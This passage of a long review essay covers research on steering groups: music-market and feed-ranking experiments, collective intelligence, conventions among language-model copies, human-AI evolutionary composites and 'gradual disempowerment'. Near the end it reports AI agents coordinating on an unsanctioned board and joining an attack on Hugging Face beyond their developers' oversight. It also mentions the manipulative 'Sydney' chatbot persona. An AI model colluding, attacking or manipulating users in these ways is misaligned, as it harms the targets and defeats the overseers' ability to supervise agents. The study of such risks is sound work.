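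When people could see the download counts, the most popular songs became even more popular, and it was harder to predict which songs would become popular. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who couldn't see the counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. The rest could finish almost anywhere. One song, "Lockdown" by 52metro, ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one group that could see the counts and 40th in another.

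Early visitors had more influence than later ones because more people saw the effects of their choices. But a fan who downloaded "Lockdown" to try to make it a hit would have succeeded in one world and failed badly in another with the same action. By the standard of Chin and colleagues, that success would be luck rather than control.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, let a music market run for a while and then reversed its popularity rankings, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular, and so on through the list. Most songs then followed the false ranking, as the choices of 12,207 participants made much of the invented popularity real. However, the very best songs recovered in the long run, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Someone who can falsify the information that everyone relies on can therefore promote a mediocre song, but may be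 unable to keep an excellent one unpopular.

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested a much smaller intervention in 2013. Over five months, they randomly gave some of about 101,000 new comments on a news discussion site a single fake upvote or downvote. A fake upvote made the next person who saw the comment 32 percent more likely to upvote it, and raised its final score by 25 percent on average. A fake downvote led to more downvotes, but it also prompted other readers to upvote the comment, and the final score was about the same as it would have been without the fake vote.

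One person can therefore have a lasting influence on a crowd with a single click. The influence is modest, because the 25 percent is an average over thousands of comments and the voter could not know how any particular comment would do. It also works in only one direction, because other readers usually corrected a vote meant to bury a comment.

### Steering by rearranging the feed

Unlike any of its users, the company that runs a social network can change what millions of people see, measure how they respond and adjust the system again. It doesn't need to make a separate decision for each user, because a single ranking rule can sort everyone's posts.

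Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested this on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model looked for political posts that expressed several kinds of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. For a week, the extension moved these posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds. Control groups saw their normal feeds.

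Piccardi and colleagues asked participants how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 points colder than theirs. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X.

This is better evidence of control than a single shift in opinion, because the same people pursued opposite goals and got opposite results. The effects are uncertain, though. The true increase in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4 degrees, and the researchers measured it only the day after the experiment ended.

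In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. Each person got either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. One alternative favoured posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, another did the same and moved insulting or outraged posts down, and a third added news from reliable sources with a range of political views. The other two replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties or that a language model predicted would appeal to both sides.

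Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. The researchers found statistically significant effects on three of the ten outcomes they had chosen in advance, so this small effect needs to be replicated.

The operator of a network can clearly influence its users, but cannot yet choose the effects very precisely. The researchers designed the feed with added news to make people better informed, but it had no significant effect on their knowledge of the news. It did reduce polarisation, by slightly more than any of the feeds designed to do so. Participants overall reported somewhat worse experiences of social media.

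X's own algorithm also influences people's opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users in 2023 to use either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts they follow. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one developed more conservative views on policy and current events. For example, 25 percent of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither group changed its party allegiance.

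Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think part of the reason is that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still see after they turn it off. This may also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effects when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. So an operator who can easily shift opinion by changing the feed may be unable to shift it back by undoing the change.

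| Experiment | People | Length | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 1 week | Feelings towards the other party: 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 colder with more |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap between feelings towards the two parties: 1.5 degrees narrower |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | About 7 weeks | Political views: 0.12 standard deviations more conservative after switching to the algorithm, no significant change after switching away |

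These effects are small for any one person, but a platform can apply them to millions of people. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Robert Bond and colleagues estimated that turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the reminder than among those who saw no message. They calculated that the reminder produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through the influence of friends.

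An owner with complete authority over a platform might have this power alone, since users usually have no equivalent of a constitution to limit it. In February 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous year, had made his engineers boost his posts after one got fewer views than a post by President Biden. If the report is right, he had individual control over what people saw. But the findings of Gauthier and colleagues don't show that he chose the algorithm's political effects. The researchers cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before he owned the company.

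### Whether steering makes a group less intelligent

A group may become worse at solving problems when one person gains control of it. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks that included solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in their scores. The researchers called it collective intelligence, by analogy with the general factor that psychologists find in individual IQ tests.

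The members' intelligence was only weakly related to this factor. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower, with a correlation of −0.41. This moderately strong correlation doesn't establish that dominant speakers caused the low scores. In some groups, one or two people might do all the talking because the others have nothing to suggest.

Other researchers doubted that the factor existed or thought it measured something else. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data in 2017 and argued that scores on different tasks were too weakly related to support a single factor. That same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people and found that members' individual IQs explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from taking turns to speak.

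In 2021, Christoph Riedl and colleagues combined data from 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found good evidence for the collective intelligence factor, and concluded that how well members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did. This makes the factor considerably more credible, although the team included Woolley and others who had helped develop the idea. The study doesn't settle whether a dominant member makes a group less intelligent, because the researchers didn't randomly assign which groups had one.

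In experiments on communication networks, researchers can decide who hears from whom. In a centralised network, one person is in contact with everyone and the others have few contacts, while in a decentralised network everyone has about the same number. *The network science of collective intelligence* (Centola, 2022) reviews experiments in which people estimated a quantity, saw their contacts' estimates and then revised their own. In decentralised networks of more than about 30 people, the group's average became more accurate than the average of people who answered alone. More accurate people tended to change their estimates less, so the others gradually moved towards them.

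In a centralised network, everyone moves towards the person in the middle, whether that person is right or wrong. Suppose an ox weighs 1,200 pounds and the average guess is 1,250. A central person who guessed 1,150 would at first pull the average towards the truth, while one who guessed 1,400 would pull it away. Centola argues that most people share the group's bias, so most of them would make its estimate worse if they were in the middle.

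Centralisation can help when people can see how accurate others have been and choose whom to listen to, because the group then becomes centred on its most accurate members. A centralised network also works well for simple problems when people can see how good each solution is, because the best one spreads quickly.

Harder problems require people to keep trying different approaches. In one experiment that Centola describes, teams of data scientists competed to solve complex problems. In some teams, everyone could see all the solutions, and in others, each person could see only a few. The fully connected teams never found the best solution, but half of the others did. When a fairly good solution spreads too quickly, people copy it and stop looking for a better one. The fully connected teams had no leader, so a group can lose useful disagreement without anyone steering it. A leader whose ideas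 everyone copies could have the same effect.

Steering from outside the discussion may be easier. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment on rankings for social media feeds. A ranking designed for "intelligence" made participants' factual judgements more accurate than a random order or a ranking designed for engagement did. Another ranking, designed to bridge political divides, sometimes increased agreement between liberals and conservatives. An operator can therefore make a network more accurate while steering it, but only if the operator wants accuracy.

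### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeated the naming experiment with AI. They created groups of 24 or more copies of the same language model, paired the copies at random and asked each one to pick a letter. Copies gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy's prompt included a record of only its own last few encounters and did not mention a wider group. Every group still settled on one letter.

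The groups also developed preferences that their members lacked. When the researchers offered the letters Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 with no memory of earlier rounds chose each about half the time, yet the groups usually settled on M. The preference appeared once the copies had some experience. After failing to match with M and then with Q, a copy chose M next in 85 percent of cases. After failing in the opposite order, it chose Q in only 45 percent. This asymmetry made M more common, so later copies were more likely to match by choosing it. Testing each copy separately before it had met any others would have missed the preference.

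This preference greatly changed how many committed members it took to overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues needed between 2 and 67 percent of the group, depending on the model and the letter. Some groups of Llama 3.1 that started with the less favoured letter switched to the other without any committed members. A person promoting the favoured letter in such a group would seem to have steered everyone, even though the group would have switched anyway.

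The models were from 2023 and 2024, and each group consisted of copies of a single model, so groups of newer or mixed models may behave differently. But the wide range is a good reason not to treat 25 percent as a fixed threshold, even for people. Ashery and colleagues cite estimates from outside the laboratory that run from 0.3 percent for some changes in language and behaviour to 40 percent for conventions about women in corporate leadership.

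### From small groups to whole societies

Experiments like these are good evidence that a cause can have a certain effect, because researchers can randomly assign the cause and keep everything else the same. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a society. A quarter of a group of 24 is six people, but a quarter of a country of 40 million is 10 million, and getting that many people to act together usually takes parties, churches, unions or money. However, people in a society don't meet at random, so a minority that is tiny nationally might make up a quarter of one town or profession and change the convention there, and the change might then spread.

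The committed minorities in these experiments also had no organised opponents. In politics, a campaign that gains support usually provokes a campaign against it, and rivals can copy whatever methods work. Opposition can also arise without organisation, as when readers corrected the fake downvotes on comments. Experiments with one committed group therefore tend to overstate how easily that group could steer a society where other groups have competing aims.

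The feed experiments may instead underestimate how much a platform could influence people. Stray and colleagues could not change what participants saw on their phones, and the participants' friends still saw the normal feeds. The researchers expect that a platform could have larger effects by changing the ranking for everyone, partly because journalists, politicians and other people who post for a living would adapt to it. That is plausible, but the same people might also learn to disguise hostile posts so that the algorithm would promote them.

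Researchers also can't restart a society to see what would have happened otherwise. In the music market, anyone who saw only the world in which "Lockdown" came first could easily have concluded that its early fans knew how to make a hit. Historians see only one world, and they may credit the leader of a successful movement with an outcome that the same actions would not have produced again.

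## Whether machines in the network weaken people's hold on it

People can often influence a collective because it needs something from them. Strikers can close a factory that cannot run without them, and soldiers can bring down a ruler by refusing to fire on a crowd. Parliament got its chance to regulate the East India Company when the company needed a loan. As AI systems take over more of a collective's work, the collective may need people less, and people may become more dependent on the AI systems. Some evolutionary biologists think this could end with people and AI as parts of one organism. Some AI researchers fear that economies and governments that no longer need people will stop serving them.

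### What it would take for selection to act on people and AI together

Paul Rainey, like McShea, doubts that human societies will become organisms, because societies don't leave offspring that resemble them. He is much less sceptical about a human-AI composite, in which people and AI systems are so closely bound that natural selection acts on them as one unit. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that a person and their AI system could become such a unit, and that the change is "imminently realizable". Carmel and colleagues, in their introduction to the journal issue, placed the paper among its more speculative work.

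Selection can act on composites of people and AI assistants only if the composites vary, reproduce, and have offspring that resemble them. People meet all three conditions on their own. An AI assistant varies because it adapts to its user, but it has no offspring.

Rainey's central idea is that the surroundings can supply what the parts lack, which he calls scaffolding. He imagines bacteria in a pond where only the surface has enough oxygen. The cells can stay at the surface only by clinging to reeds, so each reed carries a separate mat of cells that grew from a single coloniser. When one mat becomes too heavy and sinks, a cell from another mat takes over the empty reed. The spacing of the reeds is enough to make the mats vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, although the cells have evolved nothing for the purpose.

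Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested a similar arrangement for Rainey's paper. They filled 60 small wells with two strains of a bacterium, one red and one green. An even mix looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to yellow, used each to start two new ones with samples of about 100 cells, and discarded the rest. After 35 rounds, the communities were still mixed. When they chose the 30 at random as a control, the faster-growing green strain took over every well. Selection on whole communities had overcome selection on individual cells, even though the two strains had no way of reproducing together.

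Rainey thinks laws or customs could do for people and AI what the researchers did for the bacteria. Suppose a law required every child to have an AI system that began as a copy of a parent's. One family's system has learned to push its user to see a doctor early, while another's helps its user put it off. If the first habit leads to more surviving children, composites with that habit will become more common. The copying rule is enough for this to happen, without anyone building AI into human genes. Parents already do a little of this when they hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions.

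The AI system would depend on its user from the start, but the user could at first live without the AI. Rainey expects selection on the pair to make people more dependent on AI, until the pair no longer needs the law to hold it together.

A sceptic could say the same about hammers, which also affect people's chances of survival and change as people pass on the designs. Rainey accepts that the two cases are strikingly similar, but says a hammer can hardly learn from its user or respond in real time. He thinks that because AI can do both, people and AI could adapt to each other quickly.

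The copying rule might be easy to introduce, but its evolutionary effects would probably be slow. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in ten weeks, whereas 35 human generations, at 28 years each, would take 980 years. AI systems change within months, so a child would soon want something better than a copy of a parent's old one. Most people also use models from a few companies, which can update all their users' systems at once. A child's AI would then resemble the neighbours' almost as much as the parents', so there would be little inherited difference between families for selection to act on.

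The researchers also controlled the experiment, and their preference for yellow kept the bacteria mixed. Whoever wrote a rule for copying AI systems would have similar power. Rainey worries that a state or religious group might serve its own interests by altering what parents pass on. A few people could then have considerable control over what the next generation believes, centuries before selection had any noticeable effect.

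### Which arrangements would create a new individual

In 2025, Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg compared people and AI to the two microbes that formed the first complex cell. They imagine a future in which people provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the informational hub, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). They see early signs of this in AI's influence on how people choose partners, careers and education, and in people training AI systems that then change human behaviour. But they think the outcome will depend more on institutions than on technology.

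Hochberg says that many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. People who would lose their own autonomy may find this less reassuring than those who care mainly about the whole. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* reports that the two biologists find it hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive. They want people to study past transitions so that humans can steer this one and keep their agency.

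Influence and dependence do not by themselves make a new individual, and Rainey is stricter about this in a 2026 paper. It aims to clarify how biologists could recognise such a transition, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* Rainey, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three arrangements:

- **AI that lasts but does not reproduce.** Today's language models broadly fit this description, since companies keep retraining them and retain the improvements. Such systems could change which people thrive, but there would be no composite parents with composite offspring, so no new individual would form. The closest case would be a society that let people have children only if they used a particular AI system.
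- **AI that reproduces and evolves by itself.** People could form partnerships with such systems, much as the two microbes did, and selection could come to act on the partnership. This could create a new individual. But the AI would have interests of its own, so people would need some way to punish bad partners or choose better ones.
- **AI that children inherit from their parents.** This is the arrangement from the 2023 paper, and it could also create a new individual. Rainey considers it the clearest example of an "autogenic" transition, in which a lineage produces the new part itself instead of joining with an outsider.

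Rainey uses certain cancers to show that a product of a lineage can become an independent competitor as well as a new part. These cancers, found in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, spread from one animal to another. They began as an animal's own cells and have since evolved as separate populations for many generations.

Businesses might become composites of people and AI sooner than families. Nejad Kourki objected to treating societies as organisms mainly because they seldom produce more societies like themselves, and Rainey agrees that businesses don't ordinarily reproduce either. But suppose a chain of clinics stored its procedures, staff training and decision-making rules in an AI system. It could copy the system to another city, where the copy would recruit new staff and run a clinic much like the original. If some copies did better than others and became the source of further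 copies, competition could select among these composites over years instead of centuries.

The idea is plausible, but franchises already copy themselves using manuals and are not considered organisms. AI would have to make the copies much more faithful and let differences between them build up over many generations. The owner might also keep control of every copy, in which case the clinics would remain one company with many branches. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt considers it still unclear how people and self-copying AI lineages would come under this kind of selection at all.

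Rainey bases a warning about control on the origin of the complex cell, which formed from two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that whoever starts a transition will end up in charge, and Rainey thinks people could end up like the mitochondrion, regulated by AI even though they invented it.

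He does not predict this, but the comparison shows that a part can be needed without having control. A complex cell depends on its mitochondria for energy, but they don't control what it does. Workers have power over an employer because they can refuse to work, which mitochondria cannot do. People who supplied an AI-run society with something essential would likewise have power over it only if they could withhold what they supplied.

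### Whether the composite would have a mind

If people and AI became a single unit of selection, they would not necessarily share a mind. Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that many biological collectives are evolutionary individuals without being cognitive ones. A person and an AI system could also think together more and more closely without ever being selected as a unit.

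Shi distinguishes five levels of integration and reserves the term "cognitive individual" for a system whose parts jointly maintain and revise what it represents. A driver can depend completely on a navigation device, but the device remains outside the driver's thinking.

| Level | What it involves | Status, according to Shi |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | The person could stop using the AI without having to reorganise how they think | Current tools |
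| Cognitive scaffolding | The AI finds or organises information, while the person sets goals and judges the results | Common today |
| Recurrent coupling | The person and the AI develop lasting routines in which each responds to the other | Emerging |
| Partial informational integration | Shared records make what they do next depend on their history together | Possible with some AI agents and workflows |
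| Constitutive integration | They jointly maintain and revise memories that both can use for many purposes | Not established |

Researchers could test for the highest level by looking for evidence of a shared memory. Suppose a woman tells her assistant that it has recorded the wrong reason for a quarrel with her brother, and it corrects the record. Months later, the assistant reminds her of something he said that day, and she comes to remember the quarrel differently. Such exchanges would be evidence of a shared memory if they went on for years and affected how she planned, wrote and felt about her family, but not if she only looked up dates.

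People can depend on a system at any of these levels, but the level affects how much of it they can access. At the highest level, a person would have access to much of what the composite represents because they helped to maintain it. At the lower levels, they might rely on the AI for every decision and still see only its recommendations. Shi's definition of the highest level also requires the memories to fit with human goals and judgement, so a composite in which the AI made all the revisions would not qualify. Tight integration might therefore be less safe in practice than the definition suggests.

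### Economies and states that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without becoming part of a new organism, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Each system might do exactly what its user asked.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things, and partly because the systems cannot work without people's labour, thought and cooperation. They believe the second reason matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI made human participation unnecessary, both kinds of influence would weaken. A strike, for example, has no effect on an employer who can replace the strikers with software.

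AI could weaken people's hold on the economy by replacing them as workers, which would also reduce their role as customers. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. A customer can buy coffee at a café because she earns wages, and she earns wages because someone needs her work. If AI systems could do most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in those jobs would lose business to companies that didn't. AI-run businesses would then account for more of the spending, and they might put more of their money into computing power than into things people want, such as coffee.

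People could still be comfortable if they owned shares or received state benefits, but they would direct a shrinking part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worst case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until some could no longer afford necessities. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while automation is partial, then collapse before machines can do everything. Rising pay in the first years of automation would therefore be weak evidence about its later effects.

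States might also come to depend less on their citizens. A government usually needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and has to avoid angering too many of them at once. If it could tax AI companies, automate its offices and use machines for surveillance and policing, it would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft laws and explain them.

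Culture is the least obvious of the three cases. Until now, ideas have needed human minds to spread, so an idea that destroyed the communities holding it tended to die out with them. AI systems can now carry ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users' conversations with it went viral and became part of the training text for later models. Other companies' models can now easily adopt the same personality. Sydney did little harm, but Kulveit and colleagues see it as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily.

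Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the economy stopped serving people, relying on the state to step in would move the problem somewhere else. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for money, but it would no longer depend on them for taxes. In a later essay, Kulveit compared such answers to a shell game because they move the problem to wherever nobody is looking.

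### How well the argument holds up

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil. Oil states can often ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one since, so a state that already has strong institutions may keep them when a new source of money appears.

Political scientists disagree about how general the oil effect is. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied data going back to the nineteenth century and found that oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that a harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil industries that foreign companies had controlled. If they are right, who collects the profits from AI matters a great deal. A government that owned the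 AI companies might need its citizens less than one that had to bargain with private owners, although those owners could also become too powerful.

The oil comparison may also understate the danger. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state that doesn't need people to staff its ministries and armed forces, as even the richest oil state does.

Another difficulty is that states already support many people whose labour they don't need. Pensioners rarely work or serve in the army, yet in many democracies they receive a large share of public spending. They vote, and most workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old. This shows that rules and relationships can protect people who have no economic leverage, though not necessarily everyone at once, because pensioners live in societies that still need other people's work.

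The argument also depends on how complete automation becomes. If AI systems could design a data centre but not wire it, electricians would have a lot of leverage. But they might use it only for themselves, and a government could keep a small group of essential workers happy while ignoring everyone else.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as bystanders. He says they describe only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out the resistance that major technological changes have repeatedly provoked. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička thinks future opposition could be stronger because many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may find it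 easier to organise.

Jedlička expects society to divide. Employees of AI companies, and others whose incomes depended on those companies, would defend the technology, while people who had lost work or autonomy would oppose it. The conflict might begin well before AI could do what either side expected, because people act on what they believe is coming. He calls this kind of sudden social break a "social singularity".

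Kulveit and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They think people might fail to notice the change or to coordinate against it. Apparent prosperity could hide it, companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and states could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička replies that their account gives conflict only a marginal place. He is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely, but people can still end up powerless after a great deal of conflict. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and power looms did replace hand weavers.

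The writers' strike supports his objection only in part. It won some limits on AI, which is evidence that organised workers can change how companies use the technology, but it worked because the studios needed writers. Automation would weaken tools such as strikes, so people may have more joint control over AI now than they will once it can replace them. Limits won today would outlast workers' bargaining power only if they were written into laws or contracts that somebody was still willing to enforce.

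Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union regulates markets more closely and protects workers more strongly than the United States, so it might absorb the shock better. China's Communist Party could slow or redirect the technology. These differences make it less likely that everyone would lose influence at the same time, and they let people see which policies work.

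But countries also compete, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that kept people in charge of its army or economy might fall behind one that handed more decisions to AI. Whether diversity protects people therefore depends on how far caution sets a country back, and on whether the cautious countries can agree to limit the competition. The Chinese example also fits Jedlička's argument awkwardly, since a ruling party might keep control of AI without giving its citizens any more control than before.

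### How much people already rely on AI

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) distinguish a person's reliance on AI from their control over it. They sort human-AI pairs by how sophisticated the AI is, how much it and the person exchange, and how well the person can monitor and correct what happens.

A person and their robot vacuum cleaner form what has been called an instrumental hybrid. The person makes the decisions and the machine does a narrow task, so one person can use only as many machines as they can supervise. In a cooperative hybrid, such as a lawyer drafting a contract with a language model, the AI does more by itself, and the arrangement lasts only as long as the AI's behaviour remains compatible with the person's goals. In an integrated hybrid, person and machine are so closely connected that perception and decisions are spread across both.

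Solé and colleagues divide integrated hybrids into regulated and dysregulated ones. A man who talks to an AI system all day, but checks what it tells him and ignores it when it is wrong, is still regulating it. Close contact may even help, because he can correct mistakes quickly. Another man might spend as long with a chatbot that agrees with everything he says, and gradually become convinced that his colleagues are plotting against him. His conversations would strengthen the error instead of correcting it. This can happen to intelligent people, because it comes from a loss of correction rather than a lack of ability.

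The distinction is useful because time spent with AI, though easy to measure, is a poor guide to who is in control. But the distinction is only conceptual, since Solé and colleagues place their examples in groups by judgement and do not measure how many people fall into each.

Other researchers have started to take such measurements. In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's values or view of reality, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. Some users had the chatbot write emotionally important messages and apparently sent them word for word.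 Conversations with more potential for harm tended to get higher ratings from users, and became more common over time.

These figures suggest that most people still regulate their use of AI, at least in a single conversation. Even at these low rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have tens of thousands of severe cases. The researchers measured the potential for harm and usually could not see what users did next. They also studied only one company's chatbot, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

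Experts can become dependent on AI as well. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. The doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of these patients before the clinics adopted the system and in 22.4 percent a few months afterwards.

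If the AI caused the drop, a clinic that lost access to it would be worse off than one that had never had it. The clinic would therefore find it harder to refuse a price rise or an unwelcome change to the software. The study can't rule out other causes, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways they didn't measure. Still, it is a good example of how a person can keep the final say over a decision while becoming less able to make it alone.

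### What groups of machines reveal about mixed groups

In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

This is strong evidence that AI agents can coordinate without their developers' permission. It also shows a weakness in supervising them one at a time, since someone checking a single agent might miss what the group was doing. The conventions that formed among copies of a language model suggest the same problem, since no copy favoured them at the outset.

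Both cases involved groups made up entirely of machines, so they don't show what happens when people are members too. The experiments on human conventions don't show this either, because they included no machines. In a mixed group, people might notice the messages, object or switch the agents off. They might also be slower than the agents, misunderstand what they were reading or decide to help.

In 2017, Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis asked 4,000 people to solve a puzzle in networks of about 20. Each person had to choose a colour that none of their neighbours had chosen, but could see only those neighbours. They added three simple bots to some networks. When the bots had central positions and occasionally chose a colour at random, the median solving time fell by 55.6 percent. The random choices disrupted arrangements that looked fine to each person but prevented the whole group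 from finishing. They also changed how people responded to one another, so the benefit spread beyond the bots' neighbours.

The group did better with the bots, even though the bots were far less intelligent than the people. This is encouraging, but the game had one correct kind of solution, and everyone wanted to find it. In a society where people want different things, the same technique could help one side over the others.

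Shirado and Christakis decided where to place the bots and how often the bots would choose at random, and the players had no say in either. If a few companies supply most of the AI members of a network, those companies will make the equivalent choices for everyone unless users or governments gain the power to make those choices.
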